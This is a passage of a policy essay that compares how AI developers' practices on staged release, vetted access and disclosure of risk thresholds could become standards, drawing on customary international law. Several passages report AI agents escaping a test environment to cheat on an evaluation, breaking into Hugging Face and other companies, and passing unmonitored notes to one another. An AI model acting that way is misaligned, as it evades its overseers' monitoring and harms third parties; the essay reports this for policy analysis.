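Commercial advantage is harder to rule out. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether the alarm over Mythos was marketing, in which people brought up GPT-2. Project Glasswing's launch partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell access to Claude, so early access may have strengthened valuable business relationships. Still, a company interested only in publicity could have gotten it with less sacrifice. Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. Many users complained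 that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic says that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses has real drawbacks.

Government pressure explains the staged release of GPT-5.6 and may have influenced every release since. It is a much less likely explanation for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted almost two months before the executive order. Mythos Preview is therefore the best evidence that a developer will hold back a model because it thinks it should.

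OpenAI's reasons for staging access are less consistent. When it announced GPT-5.6, it attributed the limited preview to the government's request, but also said it had chosen a phased release because of uncertainty about the model's capabilities. Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A company can regret a duty that it accepts, but these statements suggest that OpenAI does not think it owes the public a staged release.

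Two practices have therefore hardened to different degrees. Giving a new model to only a few customers for the first days or weeks is still a habit, and OpenAI was able to drop it in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the public already had that model's predecessor, so OpenAI could argue that there was less need for caution. Restricting the most dangerous security functions to vetted users is closer to an expectation. Anthropic and OpenAI both do it, Anthropic has borne real costs for it, and the government relied on it when it let Mythos 5 return before Fable. But two companies are a small basis for a general standard.

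### Models that anyone can download

Vetting works only while the developer runs the model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the files that hold its parameters. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

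A developer can still stage access before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, whose weights it eventually released to everyone, and Stability AI tried to with Stable Diffusion. A company could host a new model for three months, let vetted defenders use it to find software flaws, and publish the weights once software makers had patched those flaws. Staged access is therefore possible for developers of open-weight models, so a deliberate decision to publish immediately counts as contrary practice.

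How much an open-weight release counts depends on what the model can do. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced the results Amazon's researchers had got from Fable. Kimi's availability makes restricting Fable look pointless, but Anthropic described the task as routine defensive work that revealed none of Mythos's special capabilities. Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor. If that description is right, though, Moonshot has not yet faced the decision Anthropic faced in April, and its release of Kimi is little evidence of whether a developer may publish a model as capable as Mythos.

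That gap may not last. An article in War on the Rocks describes Chinese models as cheap and close to the frontier, and warns that each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards them. The Council on Foreign Relations says it appears settled that the government, not companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. That may be true of Anthropic, but the US government has no comparable power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights for anyone to copy.

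Two separate practices may instead be forming, with staged access for hosted models and immediate release for open-weight ones. International law allows something similar, since a custom can bind a limited group of states. The division makes sense for weaker models, because letting everyone have them does little harm. For a model as capable as Mythos, it would defeat the purpose of vetting, because a developer could avoid checking users by giving the model to everyone, including the attackers the checks are meant to exclude.

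The first open-weight developer to build such a model will therefore provide better evidence than earlier releases. If it gives defenders a head start, or argues that its model is too weak to need one, it will be accepting that others can expect staged access from it. Staged access will be only the way some American companies sell their models if the developer publishes the weights immediately and customers and governments accept its right to do so.

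## Can a practice that is not disclosed set a standard?

Before a developer restricts a model to vetted users, it has to decide that the model is dangerous enough to warrant the restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic publish only part of how they make this decision. A rival can copy a restriction it sees, but it cannot apply the same capability threshold if it doesn't know what that threshold is. Covert operations pose a similar problem in international law. They can change how states behave without giving other states anything definite to accept or reject.

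### How much must other states know?

The International Law Commission requires practice to be known to other states, "whether or not it is publicly available". A government can therefore contribute to customary international law through a diplomatic note that its citizens never read, but its confidential conduct contributes nothing until other states learn of it.

In *Publicity in International Law-Making*, the international lawyer Marie Aronsson-Storrier shows that experts disagree about how public a state's act must be to count toward customary law. The International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, held in 2000 that acts must be public, and that a secret act which comes to light probably still does not count unless the state claims it was lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of the customary laws of war, thought it was enough for a state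 to tell one other state, or even to tell the Red Cross in confidence. Yet the study required publicity so that other states could react, and they cannot react to a message they never see.

Instead of publicity, Aronsson-Storrier would require that the public know about the conduct and that the state acknowledge it. Once the state does so, other governments know that they will seem to accept the conduct unless they respond. A legal justification strengthens the state's claim, but she would not exclude conduct that lacks one.

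Aronsson-Storrier points out that a state may hide an operation for reasons such as protecting its strategy, avoiding a diplomatic quarrel or saving a trade relationship. Some scholars instead presume that the state believes the operation is illegal. Secrecy also comes in degrees. The cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Iran in 2010 became central to legal debate although no state had openly accounted for them. She calls conduct quasi-covert when a state acknowledges it only in part, belatedly or by discussing a hypothetical case. Her main example is the American drone strikes in Pakistan under President Obama. Other governments could not easily tell what legal claim they were facing, or when they had to answer it.

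The same levels exist among AI developers:

| Level | States | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | An operation that nobody has discovered | A test result that never leaves the company |
| Known but unacknowledged | The cyberattacks on Estonia and Iran | Anonymous employees' accounts of unreleased models |
| Partly acknowledged | American drone strikes in Pakistan | A published threshold without the test or figure behind it |
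| Open | Truman's proclamation on the continental shelf | The 31% warning score for virology in GPT-6 Astra's system card |

Aronsson-Storrier's test suits AI better than the Commission's. Suppose OpenAI gave its exact thresholds in confidence to its main rivals and to the US government's testers at CAISI. That would roughly satisfy the Commission's test, because other developers and a government would know the thresholds, but it would fail Aronsson-Storrier's, because customers, independent researchers and the public would not. Rivals have an interest in lenient thresholds, so a standard that only they and one agency had accepted would be little guide to what everyone else may expect.

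### What the three frameworks disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish thresholds, but the thresholds differ in which dangers they cover and in how far a reader could apply them as written. The Google DeepMind column uses version 3.0 of the company's framework, from 2025, except for the Tracked level, which the company added in April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
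|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds, each with recommended safeguards | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Example of wording | AI progress at double the earlier rate | "Meaningful" help to novices, beyond what tools offered in 2021 | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

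The most measurable of these is the threshold for automated AI research in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a normal year's gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would require roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

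An outsider can follow that calculation but would struggle to perform it, because it depends on how much computing power Anthropic uses and how quickly its algorithms improve. Companies tend to guard such facts from competitors, so the threshold is hard to check even though it is definite.

Anthropic's other thresholds depend more on judgement. For example, one applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts Mythos largely because of what it can do in cybersecurity. A rival therefore cannot tell from the policy how good at hacking a model must be before Anthropic would restrict it.

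Google DeepMind's wording for weapons refers to "reference scenarios", so nobody can apply it without knowing the scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using early-warning tests and then explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Tracked levels, which start an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. The extra level gives readers earlier notice of what the company is watching, but it is also another threshold whose position they have to take on trust.

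Vague wording is partly a choice. METR reports that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while assessment methods are still changing. The European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk levels, which suggests that regulators expect more precision than most companies have offered.

Anthropic gives a more basic reason, saying that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. If so, some rules that seem to be secret have not been decided yet. In place of detailed tests, the company asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one.

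Readers do know who judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how much evidence would change the decision.

Frequent revisions make it even harder for a threshold to spread. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the four versions lasted longer than 43 days. Anthropic publishes each new version and marks the changes, but a competitor that adopted one version's wording could still find it out of date within weeks.

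### From the wording to the release of Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the best case for following a threshold from its wording to a release. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems unaided. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

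On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level of capability in Astra. It announced this the next day without giving any scores, but it did disclose an important part of its decision rule. OpenAI begins to act when it cannot rule out the Critical level, before it has shown that a model has reached it.

That finding led to the pauses and monitoring inside OpenAI, which took substantial time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. For two weeks, OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so partly because of Astra and partly because OpenAI's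 own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on 1 September, after more tests, the company judged that Astra did meet the threshold. The same day, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would reserve the model's full power for a limited group. Kovacs (2026) covered the threshold crossing for security specialists on 2 September in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, and OpenAI released the model a day later.

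Another developer that wanted to apply the same threshold to its own model would know that Astra solved 38% of Irregular's challenges and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the lower High level, solved 15%. If its own model solved 27%, the developer could not tell whether the model met the threshold. Even a score of 40% would not be enough to tell, because OpenAI also considered other tests and expert opinion. The threshold's wording doesn't help either, because it doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

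OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is just as hard to copy. Its framework allows the release of a model this capable if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but outsiders do not know how much weaker the safeguards would have had to be for OpenAI to delay the launch.

Outsiders learn even less when a developer decides that a model has not crossed a threshold. A crossing leads to pauses, restrictions and announcements, which outsiders can observe. A finding that a model falls short usually leads to an ordinary release. The developer may publish the test results, but it makes no sacrifice that would confirm it took the question seriously. This is a serious weakness because a company in a hurry will prefer to find that its model falls short.

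OpenAI's response in Astra's case may still become a standard before its threshold does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from 2025, objected that OpenAI had said little about its tests and had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. A year later, OpenAI had worked out a response in public. A developer that builds a comparable model and does not pause unsafe workloads or monitor the model's internal use can now expect to be asked why.

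### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that developers use before release or never release. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

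The accounts are anonymous, so readers cannot weigh each person's knowledge or motives. In replying to Mills, neither company disputed that it has stronger models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The public also has indirect evidence, since unreleased models from both companies have produced major mathematical proofs.

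If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, routines built around release will not cover them. Customers cannot ask for the system card of a model that is not for sale, and staged access means little if a model never leaves the first stage. Yet internal use also carries risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using an unreleased model on long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use. OpenAI chose to publish this episode, but outsiders cannot know how many similar ones it or its competitors have not disclosed.

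The tests a developer publishes may also have been run under different conditions from those in which it uses the model internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports on a briefing on 29 September by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank. Chan said that developers often run models internally without key safeguards, and that this may have contributed to recent incidents, though he did not tie it to a particular one. He inferred from the incidents that pre-release evaluations may not have reflected how developers used the models.

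The Hugging Face break-in shows how quickly an undisclosed practice can become public. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. By October it was also justifying that decision in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which says the models had reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

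That explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since testing with every safeguard on reveals little about what a model could do without them. It also implies that it is acceptable for developers to switch safeguards off for such tests. Outsiders can now accept or contest that claim as it applies to OpenAI, which they could not do before July. Anthropic made a similar admission about tests in which its Claude models broke into three companies, so at least two developers have now acknowledged the practice.

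Disabling a safeguard is a decision OpenAI can defend, but other failings in the Hugging Face case were not deliberate and so do not count as practice. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing, and the company overlooked notes that the agents had been passing to one another for months.

Both companies have begun to say more about internal use. Anthropic has promised in its policy to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed. Its regular risk reports must also cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic makes the determination itself, so an outsider who sees no analysis cannot tell whether Anthropic has no such model or has one whose risk it judged to be lower.

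OpenAI has recommended more than it has established. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a future goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Critics can quote these documents, but they will carry more weight once outsiders can see what OpenAI does when a training run fails to meet them.

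### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that developers cannot build safety standards on judgements that nobody else can examine. She focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She thinks the industry lacks a shared understanding of how large that risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. The companies' claims are mostly too general to confirm or refute, so sending in auditors to verify them would be premature. She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

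Cotra expects three benefits from disclosure. Developers could copy one another's methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

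The first benefit is close to the Commission's knowledge condition. Developer B cannot follow developer A's monitoring practice if it knows only that A has "robust monitoring". The second benefit supports Aronsson-Storrier's stricter test, since an exchange of evidence among companies would leave out the people who bear the risk. Cotra mentions that private sharing between companies has been tried and proved very difficult, so public disclosure may also be more practical.

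Cotra's argument is strongest where developers need to agree on a level of risk and on how to measure it, as when they decide how dangerous a model must be before it should stay unreleased. Some standards about visible acts have formed with less evidence. System cards became an expectation even though readers could not check most of what they contained, and restricting dangerous security functions to vetted users is becoming one too. A developer can publish a card or vet its customers without deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

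Cotra also works for an organisation that carries out the investigations she recommends, and would benefit from greater demand for them. Her own example shows that even a willing investigator may not disclose everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods in an appendix but did not include the prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can. Developers could meet the same standard for thresholds by publishing enough for a reader to disagree intelligently.

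### Why developers withhold details

Anthropic lists four main reasons for redacting its risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The public safety concern is strongest for the content of dangerous-capability tests. A working exploit, or a detailed account of where a model helped with a pathogen, could help an attacker directly. Details of how a company protects its models from theft are sensitive for the same reason.

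This reason does not apply to everything related to the test. An attacker gains little from knowing OpenAI's warning score for virology. A developer could publish how many systems it counts as "many" without naming the systems or the flaws. Publishing a threshold might tempt a company to train its models to score just below it, but a company can already do that with its own private threshold.

Competition explains more of the silence about training methods and monitoring systems. These can be expensive to develop, and a rival could save itself the work by reading a full description. But safety measures also spread by being copied. Anthropic says it wants to influence the industry partly by setting an example, and an example has less influence if others cannot see how to follow it. The conflict between protecting an advantage and spreading a safety measure is sharpest when the same technique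 makes a model both safer and more useful.

A developer can withhold a threshold for any of these reasons without hiding anything discreditable. But other developers need to know what the threshold is to adopt it, so one kept private for good reasons can still fail to become a standard.

### When withholding becomes the practice

Other developers cannot adopt the undisclosed parts of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds, so those parts cannot become a shared standard. But everyone who follows the industry knows that developers withhold such details, and the companies say so openly. The practice of withholding therefore meets both of Aronsson-Storrier's conditions, though the withheld details meet neither. This practice could become a permissive standard under which a developer may release a powerful model without revealing exactly how it decided that the model was safe enough.

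Anthropic's rules on redaction make the habit of withholding evidence more definite and also limit it. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. The reviewers see an almost complete version and publish their opinion, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

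The concession is narrow, because a heavily redacted report on a model below that threshold does not require a review, even if the model is dangerous in some other way. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant, although at least 200 employees can read the full report and object. If other developers copied this arrangement, they would have to explain their omissions but would still have broad freedom to make them.

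OpenAI has not disclosed its limit on how much monitoring ability it will accept losing, but it has promised to say more, so the case is useful to follow. If it publishes a figure, or explains why it cannot, it will have treated the omission as something it had to correct or justify. If it does not keep the promise and no customer, rival or government asks about it, the next developer to withhold such a limit will find it easier to call this normal.

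## What do silence and objection do to a practice?

If OpenAI never publishes its limit on lost monitoring ability and nobody asks about it, the company could treat the silence as acceptance. But people may have forgotten the promise, or may have complained in private. International lawyers face the same ambiguity, because governments ignore most of what other governments do. Under international law, silence counts as acceptance, or acquiescence, only if the silent party knew of the practice and had reason and time to react. A state that objects while a custom is forming can sometimes avoid being bound by it, and if enough states object, the custom never forms.

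### When silence counts as acceptance

Under the International Law Commission's conclusion 10(3), a state's silence about a practice can be evidence that it accepts the practice as law only if two conditions are met. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, as they usually do when a practice harms a state's interests or rights. The state must also have been in a position to react, meaning it knew of the practice and had enough time and ability to respond. Nobody has to prove that a government knew of a practice if it was so widely publicized that the government must have known.

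These conditions help rule out other reasons for keeping quiet. Suppose a coastal state closes a bay to foreign fishing boats. A landlocked country's silence shows very little, because the country has no boats to send. A neighbour whose fleet depends on the bay has every reason to protest, so ten years of silence suggest that it considers the closure lawful. If the coastal state closed the bay only last week, or by an unpublished order, even the neighbour's silence means nothing yet.

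The Lieber Institute's *A Matter of Principle(s)?* describes acquiescence as a sequence in which one party makes a claim, and another learns of it but then stays silent or reacts inadequately. Because the sequence starts with a claim, others cannot acquiesce to conduct that asserts nothing. In 2008, ruling on a dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over a small island, the International Court of Justice similarly held that silence can amount to acquiescence, "but only if the conduct of the other State calls for a response".

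### Norway's fishing limits, 1869–1951

In 1869 Norway reserved a stretch of coastal water for its own fishermen. States generally measured such waters from the shoreline, following its bends. Norway instead drew a straight line between two islands and measured from that, which enclosed more sea. It did the same further up the coast in 1889. In 1935 it applied the method to its whole northern coast, with lines joining 48 points; one line was 44 nautical miles long. British trawlers stood to lose valuable fishing grounds, and Britain took Norway to the International Court in 1949.

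The Court ruled for Norway in the *Fisheries* case on 18 December 1951. It relied heavily on geography, since thousands of islands and rocks make Norway's shoreline almost impossible to follow. It also relied on the silence of other governments, which had left Norway's method unchallenged for decades. The Court took this as a sign that they did not consider the method unlawful.

Britain replied that it had not known Norway was applying a general system. The judges did not accept that a maritime power with a strong interest in North Sea fishing could have missed the 1869 decree, especially as France had promptly asked Norway to explain it. Britain made its first formal protest in 1933, 64 years after the decree.

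That figure overstates the significance of Britain's silence. British fishermen had stayed away from the Norwegian coast for almost three centuries and began to return only in 1906, so the lines did not affect them for the first 37 years. The Court thought that Britain's traditional concern with the law of the sea had given it enough reason to react. A stricter judge might have counted only from 1906, which would still have left 27 years without a formal protest.

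### The map of Preah Vihear, 1908–1962

A treaty of 1904 placed the border between Siam, now Thailand, and French-ruled Cambodia along the watershed of a mountain range. Siam asked French officers to draw the maps, which appeared in 1908. One of them showed the clifftop temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, although Thailand later argued that the temple was on the Thai side of the true watershed. When the maps reached Bangkok, Siam's interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for 15 more copies for provincial governors.

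Siam then missed several chances to object. It negotiated with France over the border in 1925 without mentioning the temple. In 1930 Damrong visited the site, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Siam did not protest. Siam's own survey of 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, but Siam went on using maps that put the temple in Cambodia. It did not raise the temple in further negotiations in 1937 either.

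Thailand stationed guards at the temple after the Second World War, and Cambodia, by then independent, sued. On 15 June 1962 the International Court awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. The Court held that Siam should have reacted within a reasonable time if it disagreed with the map, and that by not reacting it had accepted the map.

The case settled a border between two states and created no custom. It does show how much a government can lose by staying silent about a specific document that it has read and that affects it. Silence is also hard to interpret. Damrong's daughter explained that Siam had kept quiet because a protest would only have given the French an excuse to seize more territory. A weak state that fears a strong one may say nothing about a claim it considers false, but the majority still treated Siam's silence as acceptance.

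### Three studies of silence

Both judgments concerned a particular state with an obvious interest in a particular act. When few governments complain about a practice, lawyers often make the much broader inference that the world has accepted it. Three recent studies give reasons to distrust this inference.

In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) examined the law on when states may use force. They define silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response to a legal position, whether a state announces the position or only acts on it. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states that use force in self-defence to report it to the UN Security Council. Lewis and colleagues compiled the most comprehensive catalogue of these reports so far. Most conduct and legal positions in this field draw no publicly visible response. Lewis and colleagues conclude that "there is no quantum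 of silence that has clear doctrinal force".

If silence alone counted as acceptance, a government could widen its right of self-defence by filing reports that nobody had time to answer. Countries with few foreign ministry lawyers would lose most, because they would seem to accept whatever they had failed to read. Lewis and his co-authors observe in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, a Lawfare summary of their paper, that governments and courts may rely more on scholarship where the law is contested. A scholar who mistakes inattention for consent could therefore influence a later judgment.

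Some writers had argued that states tacitly consented to targeted killing, in which a government kills selected people abroad, often with drones. Elisabeth Schweiger went through more than 900 UN debates and found no such consent. Her result fits the view of Bode and Huelss that American drone strikes changed what states treated as normal without creating a customary rule. Her result also suggests that anyone who claims nobody objected should explain where they looked.

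*State Silence as Acceptance* (Azaria, 2024) defines state silence as physical or verbal inaction and shows that courts have given it many names, including passivity, absence of reaction, lack of protest and, in the *Fisheries* case, "toleration". One scholar suggested in 1952 that toleration is weaker than acquiescence, and another disputed this two years later. The distinction matters because a person can tolerate a neighbour's noisy party without agreeing that the neighbour has a right to hold one every night. The Commission treats tolerance as evidence of acceptance only when it represents agreement with the practice.

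### Who could react to an AI developer?

System cards raise the same problem on a smaller scale. No reader could object to every questionable choice in the 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview. If nobody complains about a test described on page 180, the most likely explanation is that few people read that far.

To decide whether silence about a practice counts, one has to ask who knew of it, what they could have done, and why else they might have kept quiet. Suppose a developer releases a model without outside tests and discloses this in the system card. The main groups that might respond are in very different positions:

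| Group | What it probably knows | How it can react | Other reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | The system card, and whatever their own testers learn | Laws, contracts, public criticism | Fear of losing access to models or of offending an ally |
| Rivals | The system card and industry talk | Criticism, or a stricter practice of their own | They want the same freedom |
| Customers | Often only that the product works | Buying from someone else | Other people bear most of the risk |
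| Employees | Which tests the company skipped and why | Internal objection, resignation, talking to the press | Confidentiality agreements and careers |
| The public | What the press reports | Protests, letters, votes | Little time or technical knowledge |

Rival developers come closest to meeting the Commission's conditions because they follow one another's releases and understand the tests, but they also benefit when a developer skips a test. The people an attack would harm, who correspond to specially affected states, are the least likely to know that the test was skipped.

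Employees know the most, but outsiders rarely hear their objections. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes one employee's opposition to a deal between Google and the military. The employee drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The objection was serious, but nobody outside the company could have counted it until the employee described it publicly. The Commission has a similar rule for states, under which an objection voiced only at home does not count because it must reach other states.

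Governments' silence is also hard to interpret. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Soares also reports that the European Union's AI Act had imposed duties on developers since August 2025, but that the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. The Commission could have criticised OpenAI in public, but it did not yet have its main means of reacting, so its silence in July is weak evidence of acceptance.

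Its silence since August is better evidence, but the public sees only part of what regulators do. The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to assess compliance through private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It intends to use its formal powers only when those talks are not enough. An official may therefore object to a developer's practice in a meeting that nobody reports. The AI Office is also small. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team.

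Some campaigners try to object early, so that nobody can take their silence as agreement. Days before the European Commission's new powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent it a letter urging it to use them with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that they wanted this "on the record before the first decisions". If regulators do little in the first few months, nobody will be able to say that everyone was content with that.

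### The persistent objector

Timing matters just as much for a state that dislikes an emerging rule. Under the Commission's conclusion 15, a state that objects while a custom is forming, and keeps objecting, does not have to follow it. Lawyers call it a persistent objector. The requirements are strict:

- The state must object before the practice becomes law. It cannot exempt itself afterwards.
- It must make clear that it rejects the rule or does not intend to be bound.
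- Other states must learn of the objection.
- The state must repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest that it had given up, and it must not contradict itself in any significant way.

An objecting state does not have to protest on every occasion, particularly once its position is well known. But it has to prove that it qualifies for an exemption, and if it drops the objection, the rule binds it.

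In the *Fisheries* case, one of the main precedents, Britain argued that a line across the mouth of a bay could be no more than ten miles long. The Court found that no such general rule existed, and that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. Norway also benefited from other countries' silence about its own lines.

Because the Court had already rejected the ten-mile rule, its remark about Norway did not decide the case. This is one reason scholars have disputed whether states ever use the exemption. In 1985 the American lawyer Ted Stein looked for examples and found almost none beyond the cases that had announced the principle. Jonathan Charney argued in the same year that no objector had kept its exemption once a rule was well established. In a 2016 book, James Green found considerably more support for the doctrine in what states say and do.

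The Commission sides with those who accept the rule, and notes that states and courts invoke it fairly often. Turkey relied on it in 1982 at a UN conference on the law of the sea, and the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war recognises it. But one of the Commission's examples partly supports the sceptics, because several states that opposed 12-mile territorial seas eventually gave up their objections as part of a wider bargain. UN records of the Commission's debates also show that some members thought the conclusion did not belong in a guide to identifying custom, because it concerned how custom forms.

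A lone objector can at most exempt itself from a rule, but a large group of objectors can stop the rule from forming. Opposition from the nuclear powers and their allies helped prevent a ban on nuclear weapons, so they did not need to be persistent objectors to one. An objecting state may be trying to do both, arguing that no rule should exist while making sure it will be exempt if one emerges.

An AI developer probably could not claim the exemption at all. A state can argue that nobody may bind it without its consent, but a company is subject to laws it did not agree to. The landlord in *Trimarco v. Klein* could hardly have escaped liability by showing that he had opposed safety glass from the beginning. A developer's exemption would also harm many people who never dealt with the company. Developers' objections therefore matter mainly because they affect whether a standard forms, and with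 so few companies at the frontier, a few refusals can be decisive.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter, 2025

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can happen when outsiders object to an omission. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in testing. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report.

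Google at first relied on an exception for experimental releases. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model was ready for full production. But according to TIME, Google had already given the model to hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics thought the company had broken its promises. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.

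Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a 17-page update on 28 April. The update mentioned outside testers but did not name them. PauseAI called a protest for 30 June, and on 29 August it published an open letter from some 60 British parliamentarians to Hassabis. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and makes three demands:

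1. Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the release carries.
2. It should publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. It should name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so.

The signatories were resisting a lax practice that could set a precedent. They warned that other companies would not take the commitments seriously if one that had helped write them treated them as optional. They were also well placed to speak for the public, since Britain had co-hosted the summit and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

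Google denied breaking its promises. Its spokesperson said in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Google named three outside testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The objection also led Google to disclose that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release, which it had not volunteered for five months.

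This answer is good evidence that Google accepts some duty to report. Google claimed that an experimental release did not count, and later that it had complied. In both cases it assumed that people may hold it to its promise. It could instead have said that the Seoul commitments were voluntary and that it owed nobody an explanation.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3, on 18 November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reported that the British institute had received early access, and named the same three testing firms. Google also called this release a "preview", but this time it did not use the label as a reason to withhold the safety results. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the institute.

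The parliamentarians got only part of what they had asked for. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) ties its main tests to a new frontier model's first external deployment, which partly meets the first demand. But it identifies the outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". These evaluators tested a similar, earlier version of the model, and Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable.

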